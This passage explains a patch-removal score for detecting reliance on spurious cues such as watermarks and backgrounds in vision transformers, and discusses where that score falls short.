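All these networks date from 2022 or earlier, so the figures say little about the newest encoders. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, offer a more recent look at how pretraining affects reliance on shortcuts. Their method needs no groups, only a box around the object. A vision transformer receives the image as 196 patches, and the method removes them one at a time. If $\hat{y}$ is the probability of the correct class for the whole image and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the probability without patch $k$, the influence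 of the patch is $\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$. The score is the average influence outside the box divided by the average inside:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}\sum_{k \in \text{out}} \Delta_k}{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}}\sum_{k \in \text{in}} \Delta_k}.$$

In large tests on ImageNet, transformers with the same architecture relied on cues outside the object to substantially different degrees, depending on how they had been trained. For some classes, several different networks gave many images high scores. Common causes of these scores included watermarks and objects in the background.

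Kang and colleagues treat a score above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation, but a lower score doesn't rule one out. If the object fills a quarter of the image, the patches outside it have more total influence than those on it once the score exceeds one third. Removing single patches can also miss a shortcut that covers a large area. If a lake fills 100 patches, removing one leaves 99 that still show water, and the prediction may hardly change. The method is better suited to detecting a watermark in one corner than the backgrounds in Waterbirds.
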